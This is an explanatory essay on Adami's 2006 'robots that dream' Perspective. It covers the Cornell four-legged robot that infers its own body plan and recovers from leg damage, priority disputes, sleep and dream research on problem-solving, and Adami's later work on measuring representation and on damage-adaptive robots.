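# Christoph Adami's essay "What Do Robots Dream Of?" and the case for machines that model themselves

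## What robot was the essay about, and how did it learn its own shape?

"What Do Robots Dream Of?" is a two-page essay by Christoph Adami, a physicist who moved into evolutionary biology. *Science* published it on 17 November 2006 as a Perspective, a short commentary on new research. The research, in the same issue, was by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, who had built a four-legged robot at Cornell University. The robot inferred the arrangement of its own limbs from a few movements, and found a new way to move forward after it lost part of a leg. According to Conscious Robots' *What do robots dream of?* (2006), Adami argued that robots which create and update models of their own structure may adapt better to the world. Live Science's *Robots Might Benefit from Sleep, Too* reported his speculation that a robot might also gain from some "down time", which explains the essay's title.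 Adami (2015) cited both the essay and the Cornell work in *Robots with instincts*, a later piece on adaptable robots in *Nature*.

Adami was born in Brussels in 1962 and took his doctorate in theoretical nuclear physics at Stony Brook University. He then worked at the California Institute of Technology and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and by 2006 he was professor of applied life sciences at the Keck Graduate Institute in California. He is best known for Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves with random errors and compete, so that biologists can study evolution at computer speed. This field is called digital evolution. The Cornell robot was close to his interests because it worked out its own shape with an evolutionary algorithm, which copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps the better ones.

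A self-model is a robot's internal description of its own body, which it can use to predict what its movements will do. A world model describes the robot's surroundings and predicts how they will respond to its actions. Internal simulation means trying out an action on a model rather than in the physical world. Offline rehearsal, which Adami called dreaming, is internal simulation while the robot is not acting. The Cornell robot had a self-model but no world model, apart from the ground that its simulator supplied.

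### Hand-built models, or none

In 2006, engineers who wanted a robot to plan its movements usually wrote the equations for its mechanics by hand, and the control software used them to calculate motor commands. This works well in a factory, where the machine stays the same from day to day, but badly for a damaged robot, because the equations may still include a leg that has broken off. Engineers could retune the numbers in such a model automatically, but changing which parts it included or how they were joined was much harder.

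Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed in the 1980s and early 1990s that robots could largely do without such models. His best-known paper on the subject, from 1991, has the title "Intelligence without representation". Brooks was attacking an assumption of traditional AI, that a machine needs an objective inventory of the separate things around it, each identified and tracked over time and each matching one thing in the world. A robot in constant contact with its surroundings could sense and react, he argued, and let the world itself do the work of the inventory. He did not mean this quite as absolutely as the title suggests. A later historical survey, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that critics often took him to be advocating no representation at all. (Adami's own later work uses "representation" in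 a narrower sense, for the information a brain holds about the world beyond what its sensors currently supply.)

One of the main arguments on Brooks's side was that nobody can make a perfect model, at least not in a finite amount of time. Roboticists had good reason to take this seriously, because they often developed a robot's behaviour in simulators, and behaviours that worked well there regularly failed on the real machine. They called this problem the reality gap.

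But a robot without a model has to try a movement to find out what it will do, and learning to walk by trial and error took hundreds or thousands of physical attempts. A planetary rover with a broken leg might damage itself further or fall off a cliff while learning this way, as Bongard pointed out in Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured*. In *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities*, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) also cited an argument from neuroscience that sensory feedback arrives too slowly to guide fast movements, so higher animals must predict what their muscles will do. The Cornell group wanted the robot to have a model without an engineer having to write it, so software would build one from what the sensors recorded as the robot moved.

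### From a random movement to a gait

The robot had a box-shaped body 14 centimetres square and four legs, one on each side. Each leg had an upper and a lower part, with a motorised hinge at the hip and another at the knee, for eight motors in all. Eight sensors measured the joint angles, but the researchers used them only to check that the motors had reached their target positions. All the evidence about the body's shape came from two tilt sensors, which measured how far it leaned left or right and forwards or backwards.

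That is very little information, and the method works only because the researchers supplied a lot in advance. They gave the software a physics simulator and told it that the body had eight limb parts. They also limited the search to bodies whose parts start out flat in one plane, though the parts could form chains, trees or anything in between. Peter Weiss of *Science News* reported that the experiment dispensed with the mathematical model and the controller that engineers normally devise by hand. This is right about the body plan but less so about the physics, which the robot did not have to learn.

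Earlier in 2006, Bongard and colleagues had described how a computer can represent a possible body as a table of numbers with eight rows, one for each limb part. The four numbers in a row give the part to which this one attaches, the side it attaches to, the direction in which the hinge turns, and the length of the part, from 1 to 20 centimetres. Any way of filling in the table describes a body, even a lopsided one, and the simulator can put that body through a movement and calculate how it would come to rest. A random change to one number may lengthen a leg slightly or move it to a different place.

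The procedure in the *Science* experiments began with an arbitrary movement, of about five seconds, while the tilt sensors recorded the result. The software then produced 15 candidate self-models and improved them by repeated random variation, favouring those whose simulated tilt came closest to the measured one. Bongard described this to Scientific American as "a rough analogue of natural selection" among the 15. The earlier paper gives the scoring rule in full, for a version of the robot that also measured which feet touched the ground and how high the belly stood above it. For a single action the error of a model was

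*e* = *v* + (differences in foot contact) + (differences in tilt) + 10 × (difference in belly height),

where *v* is any speed that the simulated body still has at the end, a penalty for models that never settle. After several actions, the error of a model was the largest of its errors on the individual actions, max(*e*₁, …, *eₙ*). A candidate therefore could not make up for one bad failure by doing well on everything else. The robot in *Science* had only the tilt to go on. The earlier experiments suggest why this could be enough: when the task was just to estimate the lengths of the legs, models fitted with tilt data had small average errors, and models fitted without it did not.

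After one movement, many different bodies fit the data about equally well. To separate them, the software searched for the action with the greatest model disagreement, meaning the one for which the rival self-models predicted the most different sensor readings. This search distinguishes the method from ordinary trial and error. Suppose only two models are left. For action A, one predicts a tilt of 5 degrees and the other predicts 20. For action B, they predict 10 and 11. The robot performs A because the predictions are 15 degrees apart, compared with 1 degree for B. If the sensors then read 18 degrees, the result counts against the first model. A reading of 10 or 11 from action B would barely have helped to choose between the models, since a small sensor error could account for the difference.

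The robot carried out the chosen action, and the software added the new readings to the old ones and improved the models again. This cycle repeated until the robot had performed 16 actions. The software then used the most accurate model to search in simulation for a sequence of motor commands that would move the model forward, and the robot then executed that sequence. According to Scientific American, the resulting gait was a lurch in which the robot threw its body forward somewhat like an inchworm.

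No sensor on the robot measured distance travelled, but the self-model could still predict it because the model was a simulated physical body. Once the software had the shape roughly right, it could calculate any consequence of that shape, including ones for which it had no data. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson gave this as a reason for using an explicit simulation rather than an artificial neural network, though they thought a network was more biologically plausible. A network that had learned only to predict tilt could not have predicted which gait went furthest. The researchers also wanted a model that a person could check by looking at it.

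If the readings stopped matching the predictions, or an outside signal indicated damage, the cycle of modelling and testing started again from the best model so far. This second search kept the body plan the software had already inferred and varied only the sizes of the limbs. It could therefore detect that a leg had become shorter, which was the damage the researchers inflicted, but it could not have represented a leg bent into a new position. The researchers allowed 20 minutes between movements, so 16 movements took about five hours, though Bongard expected that computers working in parallel could make this much faster.

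### How well it worked

To test whether choosing the actions mattered, the team compared the full method with two reduced versions. In the first, the robot performed 16 random actions and the software then fitted its models to the whole batch. In the second, modelling and acting alternated as in the full method, but each action was random. All three used the same number of physical actions and roughly the same computing, about 250,000 simulated trials of candidate bodies before damage. The team ran each version 30 times with the intact robot and 30 times with the damaged one. Figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

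| | Random actions, models fitted at the end | Random actions, models fitted after each | Actions chosen for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the correct body plan | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error before damage (cm) | 9.62 ± 1.47 | 9.70 ± 1.45 | 7.31 ± 1.22 |
| Mean error in length of damaged leg (cm) | 5.60 ± 2.98 | 4.55 ± 3.22 | 2.17 ± 0.55 |

The top row has the most striking result, but also the least secure. With 30 runs each, chance could easily produce a gap of 13 successes to 7. If the choice of actions made no difference, a gap at least that wide in either direction would appear about one time in six (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.17). For 13 to 8, it would appear more than one time in four. Pooling the two random versions gives 15 successes in 60 runs, but the difference from 13 in 30 is still not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

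The errors are much better evidence. Before damage, the full method's average error was 2.31 centimetres below that of the first random version. The standard error of that difference is about 0.35 centimetres, so the gap is more than six times what sampling noise would typically produce. After damage, the gap to the better of the two random versions is about four standard errors. The spread also favours the full method, since runs with chosen actions ended close to one another while some of the random ones must have missed badly. Still, an average error of 2.17 centimetres is more than a fifth of the damaged leg's true length of 9.7 centimetres.

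More than half of the runs with chosen actions also ended with the wrong body plan, and a robot in the field could not look up the right one. The team therefore used disagreement between models a second time, as a sign of error. Across the 30 runs, those whose final models disagreed more tended to have larger true errors, though the relation was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.425. The researchers picked the run whose models agreed most and used its best model for the walking tests and as the starting point for all the trials after damage. The walking results therefore reflect the best of 30 attempts, as chosen by a rule the robot could have applied itself, rather than a typical attempt.

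The software used that model to search for a gait 30 times, from different random starting points, and the physical robot executed all 30 results, along with 30 random behaviours for comparison. The gaits from the model mostly took the robot forward and the random behaviours did not. There was still a reality gap, as the distances the robot covered differed from those the model predicted. The researchers blamed friction and certain symmetrical postures, from which it is hard to predict which way the body will go. But the robot walked without physically practising first, and the complaint that no model is perfect is much weaker if a rough one is enough for the job.

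The task was hard. In an earlier attempt, Bongard and colleagues locked the robot's knees, used random poses and allowed nine actions per run. They recovered the full body plan in one run out of ten.

### The soccer robots

In May 2007 *Science* printed a letter from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, *Prototype resilient, self-modeling robots* (2007), about earlier machines of this kind. On his web page on the subject, which a blog reposted as *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Selfmodeling Pdf* (2022), he complains that the reviewers at *Science* had not realised that Alexander Gloye-Förster had done this before. Gloye-Förster's team at the Freie Universität Berlin won a 2004 world championship in robot soccer. Schmidhuber had a stake in the claim, because Gloye-Förster had since joined his institute in Switzerland and the page describes the Berlin method as being in the spirit of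 a paper Schmidhuber published in 1990.

The Berlin robots ran on wheels, and a central computer steered them using a camera above the field. Each image was about a tenth of a second old by the time the resulting command took effect. At two metres per second a robot covers 20 centimetres in that time, so the computer had to predict where each robot would be. Gloye, Göktekin and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Drive and Simulate Autonomous Mobile Robots*, trained neural networks and simpler statistical models to make these predictions. The input was 42 numbers encoding a robot's positions, orientations and commands over the last six video frames, and the output was its position and orientation up to four frames ahead. The team then replaced the hand-written physics in their simulator with the trained predictor, and tested new playing software on virtual robots that slipped and overshot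 much as the real ones did.

The damage experiment comes from another of the group's 2005 articles, which a profile of Schmidhuber's laboratory on the trade site Expo21XX quotes at length. The team disconnected one of a robot's four motors, recorded it driving for a while with the camera, and retrained the predictor on the recording. With the corrected commands, the robot drove accurately again, though somewhat more slowly. The team wrote that it "heals after a few seconds", compared with about five hours for the machine at Cornell.

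This is plainly recovery from damage using a learned model of the robot's own responses, and it came before the Cornell paper in *Science*, whose reference list does not include it. Bongard did cite it in 2007, in *Synthesizing Physically-Realistic Environmental Models from Robot Exploration*. He grouped the Berlin predictor with other models that, in his view, can predict the results only of actions like those the robot has already performed. He wrote that it could predict a change of position from the current acceleration if that acceleration was within the range the team had trained it on. The Cornell robot, by contrast, built its self-model from gentle rocking motions and then used the model to find a gait it had never tried.

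The objection seems fair, but the limit would have mattered little to the Berlin team, because a soccer robot keeps repeating the kinds of movement on which the team trained the predictor. It matters more for a machine that has to find a new way of moving after damage. The Berlin predictor also linked commands to movements without representing how many wheels the robot had or where they were. In *Science*, the Cornell group had claimed only to have built the first physical system that recovers its own topology, meaning which part connects to which, "with little prior knowledge". That phrase understates what the robot was given, which included a simulator and a fixed stock of parts, but nothing in the Berlin work contradicts the claim. Schmidhuber's complaint does hold against the broader idea that the Cornell robot was the first to heal itself with a self-model.

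## What did Adami mean by a robot that dreams, and does the comparison hold?

This account of Adami's argument relies on a passage of the essay that Live Science reproduced, letters about the essay that *Science* printed in 2007, and his own summary from 2015. In the passage, a robot spends the day exploring unknown country and meets an obstacle it cannot get past. At night it reviews its recorded actions and infers a model of its surroundings from them. It uses the model to devise actions that would overcome the obstacle, perhaps favouring those that would reveal most about what the obstacle is. Adami wrote that, informally, the robot would "dream up strategies for success" and have something new to try in the morning.

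Suppose a walking robot comes to a ledge it can't get past. It has lifted its foot 4 centimetres and then 7, and hit the face of the ledge both times. A ledge 8 centimetres high or one 20 centimetres high would explain this. Overnight, the software can calculate that a lift of 10 centimetres would clear the lower ledge but hit the higher one. In the morning, trying that lift either gets the robot's foot over the ledge or rules out the lower height.

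The proposal combines three claims, and the evidence for them in 2006 was very uneven. The first, made in the Conscious Robots summary, is that an up-to-date self-model may help a robot adapt. The Cornell experiment in Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, supports this for one machine and one kind of damage. Second, Adami supposed that the method would extend from the robot's body to its surroundings. The experiment could not test this, because the researchers supplied the ground in the simulator. They had also told the software how many parts the body had, and nobody can give a robot equivalent information about a landscape it has not seen. Bongard (2007) applied the technique to terrain the following year. The third claim is that all this resembles dreaming. The experiment offered no evidence either way, because nobody had compared the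 robot with a sleeping animal.

The Cornell robot already worked largely offline. If each of its 16 movements took about five seconds, it moved for less than a minute and a half in roughly five hours and stood still while its software computed. Adami's robot would combine those pauses into one long pause at night, so the main novelty of his proposal is that the robot would model the world outside itself.

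By 2015, Adami was making a stronger claim. He wrote that earlier studies had suggested that planning "hinges on the ability to recreate a model of the world" inside the robot's brain. The model could be abstract, provided it was accurate enough for mental trial and error to find the best strategy quickly. He cited the Cornell paper and his own essay for this, which credits the Cornell robot with too much, because it had no world model. "Hinges on" also makes the model a requirement, whereas the 2006 summary, which does not mention dreams, said only that it may help.

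### Conduit's letter and the reply

In a letter to *Science* in March 2007, Russell Conduit compared the essay's idea of robot dreams with research on human sleep. MindBlog's *Robot Dreams* (2007) reproduces much of the exchange. Conduit thought the robot work fitted well with findings that people improve more at motor and visual tasks if they sleep between test and retest. Researchers generally attribute this to some recoding in the brain, which may be connected with dreaming. But he objected that human dreams combine distorted images from many times and places rather than simply replaying the day. To imitate them, he argued, a robot would need a "sleep" algorithm to shuffle its memories into new combinations, which it could then simulate. Otherwise, he asked, how would replay improve on repeated trials in the real environment?

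Conduit was right that dreams do not replay the day. Llewellyn (2016), in *Dream to Predict?*, cites studies in which dreams hardly ever reproduced whole memories. But the way dreams mix memories may not be random. Llewellyn hypothesises that a dream fuses pieces of different events that have the same meaning for the dreamer. For example, it might combine two kinds of predator because both mean danger and call for flight. The image would look bizarre but could help the brain recognise a similar situation later.

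Conduit's inference about robots does not follow, because Adami's robot does more than replay its recording. It uses the recording to build a model, from which the software can calculate the results of actions the robot has never taken, like the 10-centimetre step. Conduit would have a point if the robot only replayed the recording, since that would just repeat the same two failed steps. Shuffling the memories while building the model could even do harm. If the software paired the command for one movement with the sensor reading from another, it would be fitting its model to events that never happened.

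Simulated trials also take much less time than real ones, and a simulated fall breaks nothing. The Cornell software ran about 250,000 trials in a run with 16 physical actions. A robot would need two weeks without a break to perform that many at five seconds each, and it could not perform these at all, because they were trials of bodies it did not have. A robot can test actions in simulation without scrambled memories. Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* describes one that simulates each of its possible next actions, to a distance of about 70 centimetres. "Popperian creature" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for an animal that tests actions internally before it risks them.

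Conduit was partly right, because a search needs a source of new candidates. An evolutionary algorithm produces them by randomly changing the proposed bodies and actions, but it leaves the record of what happened intact. A more serious weakness in Adami's proposal is that it depends on an accurate model. A robot that has badly misjudged the ledge can rehearse many times in its model and still fall off, whereas a physical trial shows what actually happens.

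*Science* also printed a letter from Adami, and then a reply from Lipson, Zykov and Bongard. They pointed out that their robot had done more than replay its experiences, because it had invented brief new actions to test its rival self-models. Many of these actions looked very contorted, even though the software had optimised them for testing the models, and many of the intermediate models looked contorted too. The researchers suggested that human dreams might seem mangled and brief for the same reason. They also mentioned proposals by Gerald Edelman, William Calvin and others that processes in the brain compete with one another, as the robot's models did.

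They suggest this only as a possibility, and it has a problem. A contorted action helped the robot because it then carried out the action and read its sensors. Someone who lies still and dreams of a strange movement gets no new measurement from it. The dream could at most choose a movement to test later, and people do not usually get up and perform the movements they dreamed of.

The builders were cautious about the analogy. They allowed that robots may bear "little or no direct relation to humans and their minds", but thought it might be easier to test hypotheses about people on robots than on people. They also thought that as robots came to form their internal models indirectly, without an engineer writing them out, researchers might have to probe the machines with techniques developed for studying humans.

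### Learning the body during sleep

Sleeping animals do get real feedback from one kind of movement, twitching. In the late 1990s Mark Blumberg, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa, was watching newborn rats twitch in their sleep. Twitches come mostly in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, when people have their most vivid dreams. The usual explanation was that the brain paralyses the body during REM sleep to stop it acting out dreams, and that twitches are movements the paralysis fails to block. Gefter (2023), in *What Are Dreams For?*, recounts how Blumberg tested this by removing the rats' cortex, where researchers believed dreams originated. The pups twitched exactly as before. The review *Local Aspects of Avian Non-REM and REM Sleep* reports that cats also keep twitching when researchers disconnect the motor cortex from the brainstem.

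Blumberg's team then recorded from the brains of sleeping pups and found that neurons responded after a paw moved. Blumberg concluded that the infant brain uses twitches to learn what body it has. Twitches suit this purpose because they involve one muscle at a time, while even swallowing takes about thirty pairs of nerves and muscles working together.

This is close to how the Cornell robot worked out its own shape. In *Twitching in Sensorimotor Development from Sleeping Rats to Robots*, Blumberg, Marques and Iida (2013) reported that basic neural circuits organise themselves when researchers imitate twitches in robot models of muscles and skeleton. Bongard met Blumberg later that year. Gefter reports that someone had once remarked that the Cornell robot looked as if it was dreaming, and the team had laughed and thought no more of it. Bongard now described dreaming to her as "a safe space"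 for trying things out and retuning the body.

The most direct evidence that twitches help to build a self-model comes from Richardson, Sokoloff and Blumberg (2025), in *A transient feature of the inferior olive*. The cerebellum learns to predict what an animal will feel when it moves. In infant rats, nerve fibres from the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, carry a copy of the command for each twitch to the cerebellum. The researchers destroyed these fibres in eight rats at 12 days old and in another eight at 19 days, and compared both groups with eight controls at about 20 days. In the controls, activity in part of the thalamus closely matched the movement of the twitching limb, which the team took as the mark of a working internal model. The same was true of the rats that had lost the fibres a day earlier. In those that had lost them at 12 days, the activity came much too late.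 The rats apparently needed the signals to develop the model but could use it for at least a day without them. However, destroying the fibres also cut off whatever they carry while a rat is awake, and the team could analyse only activity tied to twitches, so the experiment does not isolate the contribution of sleep.

This evidence supports comparing the Cornell robot to a sleeping infant animal. It gives much weaker support for comparing Adami's dreaming robot to one, because that robot lies still and works on a model of the terrain, while Blumberg's rats move and are learning about their own bodies. The rats twitch even without the part of the brain that supposedly produces dreams. The effect may also weaken with age. In *Motor cortex activity during sleep and wake movements sharpens across development* (2026), the share of motor cortex neurons that responded to twitches fell from 74 percent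 in rats aged 12 days to 24 percent at 24 days.

The evidence for rehearsal without movement is thinner. The review *Role of cerebellum in sleep-dependent memory processes* (2023) tentatively suggests that the sleeping cerebellum may carry out a computation like the one it performs during waking movement, and use its internal models for offline learning.

### Does dreaming of a problem help to solve it?

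Adami's robot wakes up with something to try, and people often say they do too. In the human studies closest to his example, volunteers learned to navigate a virtual maze before going to sleep. Those who recalled dreaming about the maze improved more than those who did not (studies cited in *Experimentally inducing dreams of remote emotional memory*, 2025). But a keen participant might both dream about the maze and get better at it without the dream having helped.

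To get round this problem, researchers have to influence what people dream about. In *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people, nearly all of whom often had lucid dreams, in which the sleeper knows they are dreaming. In the evening, each person spent three minutes on each of a series of puzzles, each with its own soundtrack, until there were four they hadn't solved. The researchers asked them to keep working on a puzzle if they heard its soundtrack in a dream. Later, during each person's REM sleep, they played the soundtracks of two of the four unsolved puzzles, chosen at random.

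The sounds made people dream more about the matching puzzles. In the morning, participants solved 42 percent of the puzzles they had dreamed about and 17 percent of the others. But the researchers could randomise only the sounds, not the dreams, so this comparison has the same weakness as the maze result. Perhaps people dream about the puzzles they are closest to solving. In the randomised comparison, participants solved 30 percent of the puzzles whose sounds the researchers had played and 22 percent of the rest, which was not a reliable difference. Cueing seemed to help the 12 people who dreamed more about the cued puzzles, who solved 40 percent of those puzzles and 20 percent of the others. However, the researchers picked out this group only after seeing whose dreams the sounds had changed, and the result barely reached significance.

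Lucid dreams should come closest to Adami's robot, because the dreamer can deliberately work on the problem. Yet participants solved only one of the nine puzzles they had dreamed about lucidly, compared with six of the 13 they had dreamed about non-lucidly. Chance could easily produce that difference with so few puzzles (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.16), but the results give no sign that deliberate rehearsal in a dream works better.

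Bieth, Decat and colleagues (2026), in *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*, came closer to testing Conduit's idea that the benefit lies in recombining memories. They gave people a riddle about a girl who throws a stone that lands in the sky. (She is playing hopscotch, and in France the last part of the court is called "sky".) Those who hadn't solved it spent 90 minutes either napping or doing a jigsaw puzzle. Before and after, they looked at pairs of words connected with the riddle and rated how closely the words were related. Compared with staying awake, a nap that included REM sleep drew distant ideas closer together and weakened some strong associations that didn't help solve the riddle. This is a kind of recombination, but only five of the 44 people who had such a nap then solved the riddle, against four of the 20 who had stayed awake. These results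 don't support a benefit, but with only ten solutions in the whole experiment, they can't rule one out.

Even when sleep does help, vivid dreams may not be the reason. In *After Being Challenged by a Video Game Problem* (2014), Beijamini, Pereira and colleagues found that people who napped after getting stuck in a game were almost twice as likely to solve the problem as people who stayed awake. Nine of the 14 nappers reached slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, and all nine solved the problem. REM sleep made no significant difference.

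If larger experiments repeatedly changed what people dream about without changing which problems they solve, that would be strong evidence against the comparison. Dreaming would then look like a by-product of sleep rather than the part that helps people solve problems. The results so far weakly suggest this, but the samples are too small to settle it.

The comparison could also fail on the robot's side, if a machine did just as well by running its simulations while it walked. It probably would, given enough computing power. In the Robohub essay, the robot's simulator ran on a laptop connected to it wirelessly. An animal may have to sleep because it needs the same brain for acting and for reorganising memories, but a robot can use a second processor. It would then have to stop to run simulations only if its computers were too slow to keep up while it walked.

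### Dreaming as a name for a computation

Sleep researchers often define dreaming by experience. *Experimentally inducing dreams of remote emotional memory*, for example, defines it as any subjective mental experience during sleep. By that definition, a robot that fits a model to the day's records and searches it for new actions is not dreaming unless it also experiences something, and the proposal gives no reason to think it would. Adami's "informally" suggests that he was using the word "dream" loosely.

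Gefter says such robots do dream, if dreaming means making sense of ambiguous bodily signals, though she thinks human dreams are a deeper kind of synthesis. That condition is broad enough to include a phone that works out which way up it is from a noisy sensor, and few people would say that a phone dreams.

*Building a robotic self* (2026), a paper on what a robot would need to have a minimal self, suggests excluding phenomenal experience, meaning what it is like to be the robot, and concentrating on how a robot links sensing with movement. The same approach suits Adami's essay. Engineers can measure whether a night of simulation helps a robot get over the ledge in fewer attempts, but they could not learn from the result whether the robot had felt anything.

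## How did Adami's view of robot intelligence develop afterwards?

Adami next looked for a way to measure how much a robot knows about its surroundings. A robot that gets over the ledge in fewer attempts must have learned something overnight, but its success does not show how much it knows about the ledge. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) defined a quantity, *R*, for how much of its surroundings a brain represents. They thought that robotics in Brooks's style had stalled because it did without representations, which a robot needs whenever the right action depends on the past or on a context that its sensors don't supply. They expected evolution to produce these representations and did not want engineers to go back to writing them by hand.

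### Measuring what a brain knows

They defined a representation as only the information a brain holds beyond its current sensor readings. A digital camera can hold a detailed picture of a room without representing it, because the light coming through the lens completely determines the camera's state. A representation can also be wrong, as when an animal remembers food in a place where there is none.

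The measure comes from information theory, which counts uncertainty in bits. The entropy *H* of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. The information *I* that two variables share is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The formula is

*R* = *H*corr − *I*(*S*:*E*) − *I*(*S*:*M*),

where *E* is the state of the environment, *S* the state of the sensors, and *M* the state of the rest of the brain. *H*corr is the total correlation among the three, *H*(*E*) + *H*(*M*) + *H*(*S*) − *H*(*E*,*M*,*S*), whose last term is the entropy of all three taken together. Subtracting the two *I* terms takes out whatever the sensors reflect of the world and of the brain. This leaves the information that the brain and the world share once the sensor readings are known.

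Suppose a block moves left or right with equal probability, and a brain has one sensor and one memory node. Four cases give these values, in bits:

| Case | *H*corr | *I*(*S*:*E*) | *I*(*S*:*M*) | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor sees nothing, memory always has the right direction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensor sees nothing, memory is right nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Sensor shows the direction, memory copies the sensor | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
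| Block moves left exactly when sensor and memory agree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third case the brain is like the camera, and its *R* is zero although its memory is perfectly accurate. In the fourth, the sensor and the memory are each like a separate coin toss. The direction can be determined only from both together, so the memory counts fully toward *R*.

*R* measures the knowledge that a world model contains, but not the ability to simulate events with it, which Adami had compared to dreaming. Marstaller and his co-authors note that information about imagined worlds would not count towards *R*. If Adami's robot worked out the height of the ledge overnight, *R* would rise, but the new steps it invented for the morning would add nothing. A node that remembers which way a block was moving scores well even if the brain cannot predict the result of any action.

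### Catching small blocks

To find out whether evolution produces representations, the team simulated an agent at the bottom of a 20-by-20 grid. Blocks fell diagonally, one at a time, and the agent had to catch those two squares wide and avoid those four squares wide. It had four upward-looking sensors with a two-square blind spot in the middle, so only three of the eight possible sensor readings identified the block's size. The agent had to compare readings from at least two moments to see which way a block was moving. Marstaller and colleagues report that an agent without memory could not do the task.

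They evolved two kinds of brain, each with four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten internal ones. One was an artificial neural network, which adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a smooth curve. The other, which they called a Markov brain, consisted of on-off nodes joined by logic gates, and evolution could change both the wiring and the logic. The team did 200 runs for each kind, each starting with random brains and lasting 10,000 generations of 100 candidates. The software tested every candidate on all 80 combinations of starting position, block size and direction, and the better candidates left more copies, with random mutations.

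In 18 of the 200 runs, the Markov brains evolved to make no mistakes. No neural network achieved this, though the best made the right decision in 77 of 80 cases. *R* rose over the generations in both kinds, but it rose further in the Markov brains. As the Markov brains improved, their current sensor readings predicted their next actions less well, which suggests that internal states increasingly determined those actions. Both kinds held more information about the world as it had been two steps earlier than about its present state. The team attributed this to the two steps a brain needs to tell which way a block is moving.

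This is good evidence that evolution will produce representations when a task requires memory. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that *R* should predict success in any cognitive system. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with higher *R* tended to perform better (a rank correlation of 0.55), but neural networks showed no significant relation (−0.10). The authors suggested that neural networks have more trouble forming memories. The measurement may also be partly responsible, because the team rounded each internal value of a neural network to 0 or 1 before calculating *R*. They argued that this could not bias the result, but their derivation is exact only for very fine rounding. Rounding can only lose information, so the neural networks may have represented more than was measured.

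The evolved brains were also hard to understand. The team could write out the complete logic of one perfect Markov brain in eight equations, but could not see from them why it worked. People could check the Cornell robot's self-model by looking at it, but they could not do this with an evolved brain. *R* was partly a tool for finding out what the evolved brains contained.

### A robot that rehearsed before its injury

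In "Robots with instincts", from May 2015, Adami suggested a different idea of intelligence, in which an organism or machine is more intelligent the further ahead it can make accurate predictions. On this view even the bacterium *E. coli* has a little intelligence, because it predicts where it will find more sugar, and people have the most because they can anticipate some events millions of years away. He conceded that these long-range predictions are largely about things like the orbits of planets, which do not depend on what people do. This is a serious difficulty for the definition, because how far ahead a system can predict depends at least as much on the subject as on the system. For example, a short program that does nothing else can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

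The definition led him to a problem that his 2006 proposal had left open. Even a robot with a good model has too many possible futures to simulate, so it needs a quick way to find the promising ones. Adami found a partial answer in the paper he was introducing to *Nature*'s readers. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that could limp away about a minute after being damaged.

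Its controller had 36 adjustable numbers, which set how far, when and for how long each joint moved. Almost all settings are useless, so before any damage the software searched a simulation of the intact robot for many different ways to walk. It sorted gaits by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, in five steps from never to always, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types for six legs. The software repeatedly copied a stored gait, changed it at random and simulated it, and kept the new version if it was faster than the stored gait of the same type. After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks on one computer, it had a map of about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds. The researchers had expected to find no gait in the category where no foot ever touches the ground, but according to their *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals"*, the simulated robot turned over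 and crawled on its elbows.

After an injury, the robot tries the gait with the best prediction and measures its actual speed with a camera. The software then corrects the predictions for similar gaits as well. The corrected prediction for a gait *x* is

*μ*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(measured speeds − predicted speeds),

where *P*(*x*) is its speed in the simulation and the bracket lists the errors for the gaits tried so far. **k** holds the similarity of *x* to each of those gaits, and **K** their similarities to one another. After a single trial, and ignoring noise in the measurement, the correction is simply the error multiplied by the similarity. Say the map predicted 0.30 metres per second and the robot managed 0.05, an error of −0.25. A gait with similarity 0.8 and a prediction of 0.29 drops to 0.09. One with similarity 0.1 and a prediction of 0.25 drops only to about 0.23, so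 the robot would try that one before the first. The software also favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain, and it stops when a tested gait reaches 90 percent of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

The team tested the robot with one leg shortened, one leg unpowered, one leg missing, or two legs missing. It typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds to find a working gait. Its median speed with the new gait was between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard hand-designed gait on the same damaged body. When the researchers applied the same kind of guided search directly to the 36 numbers, without the map, it found no working gait.

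Adami attributed the speed of recovery to the robot's body, which rules out most sequences of movements and so leaves a much smaller space to search. He compared this to looking for the right direction along a line, with only two to try, instead of in a sphere, with six. The search without the map failed, which supports his view that a smaller space helps. But the researchers and their software also helped to shrink the space. The researchers chose to describe gaits by leg contact, and the software then spent two weeks finding the good ones. The choice of description does not seem to have been critical, since six descriptions picked at random from a list of 63 gave similar results.

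This robot fits the 2006 argument less well than Adami's article implies. He presented the new work as a way to search an internal model, but the six-legged robot never diagnoses its damage. The press material compares it to a person who limps on a painful knee without having had a scan. It also doesn't rebuild its self-model, and keeps only a list of gaits with corrected speeds. The Cornell robot began its recovery by working out its new shape, but the six-legged robot showed that a damaged robot can walk again without doing so.

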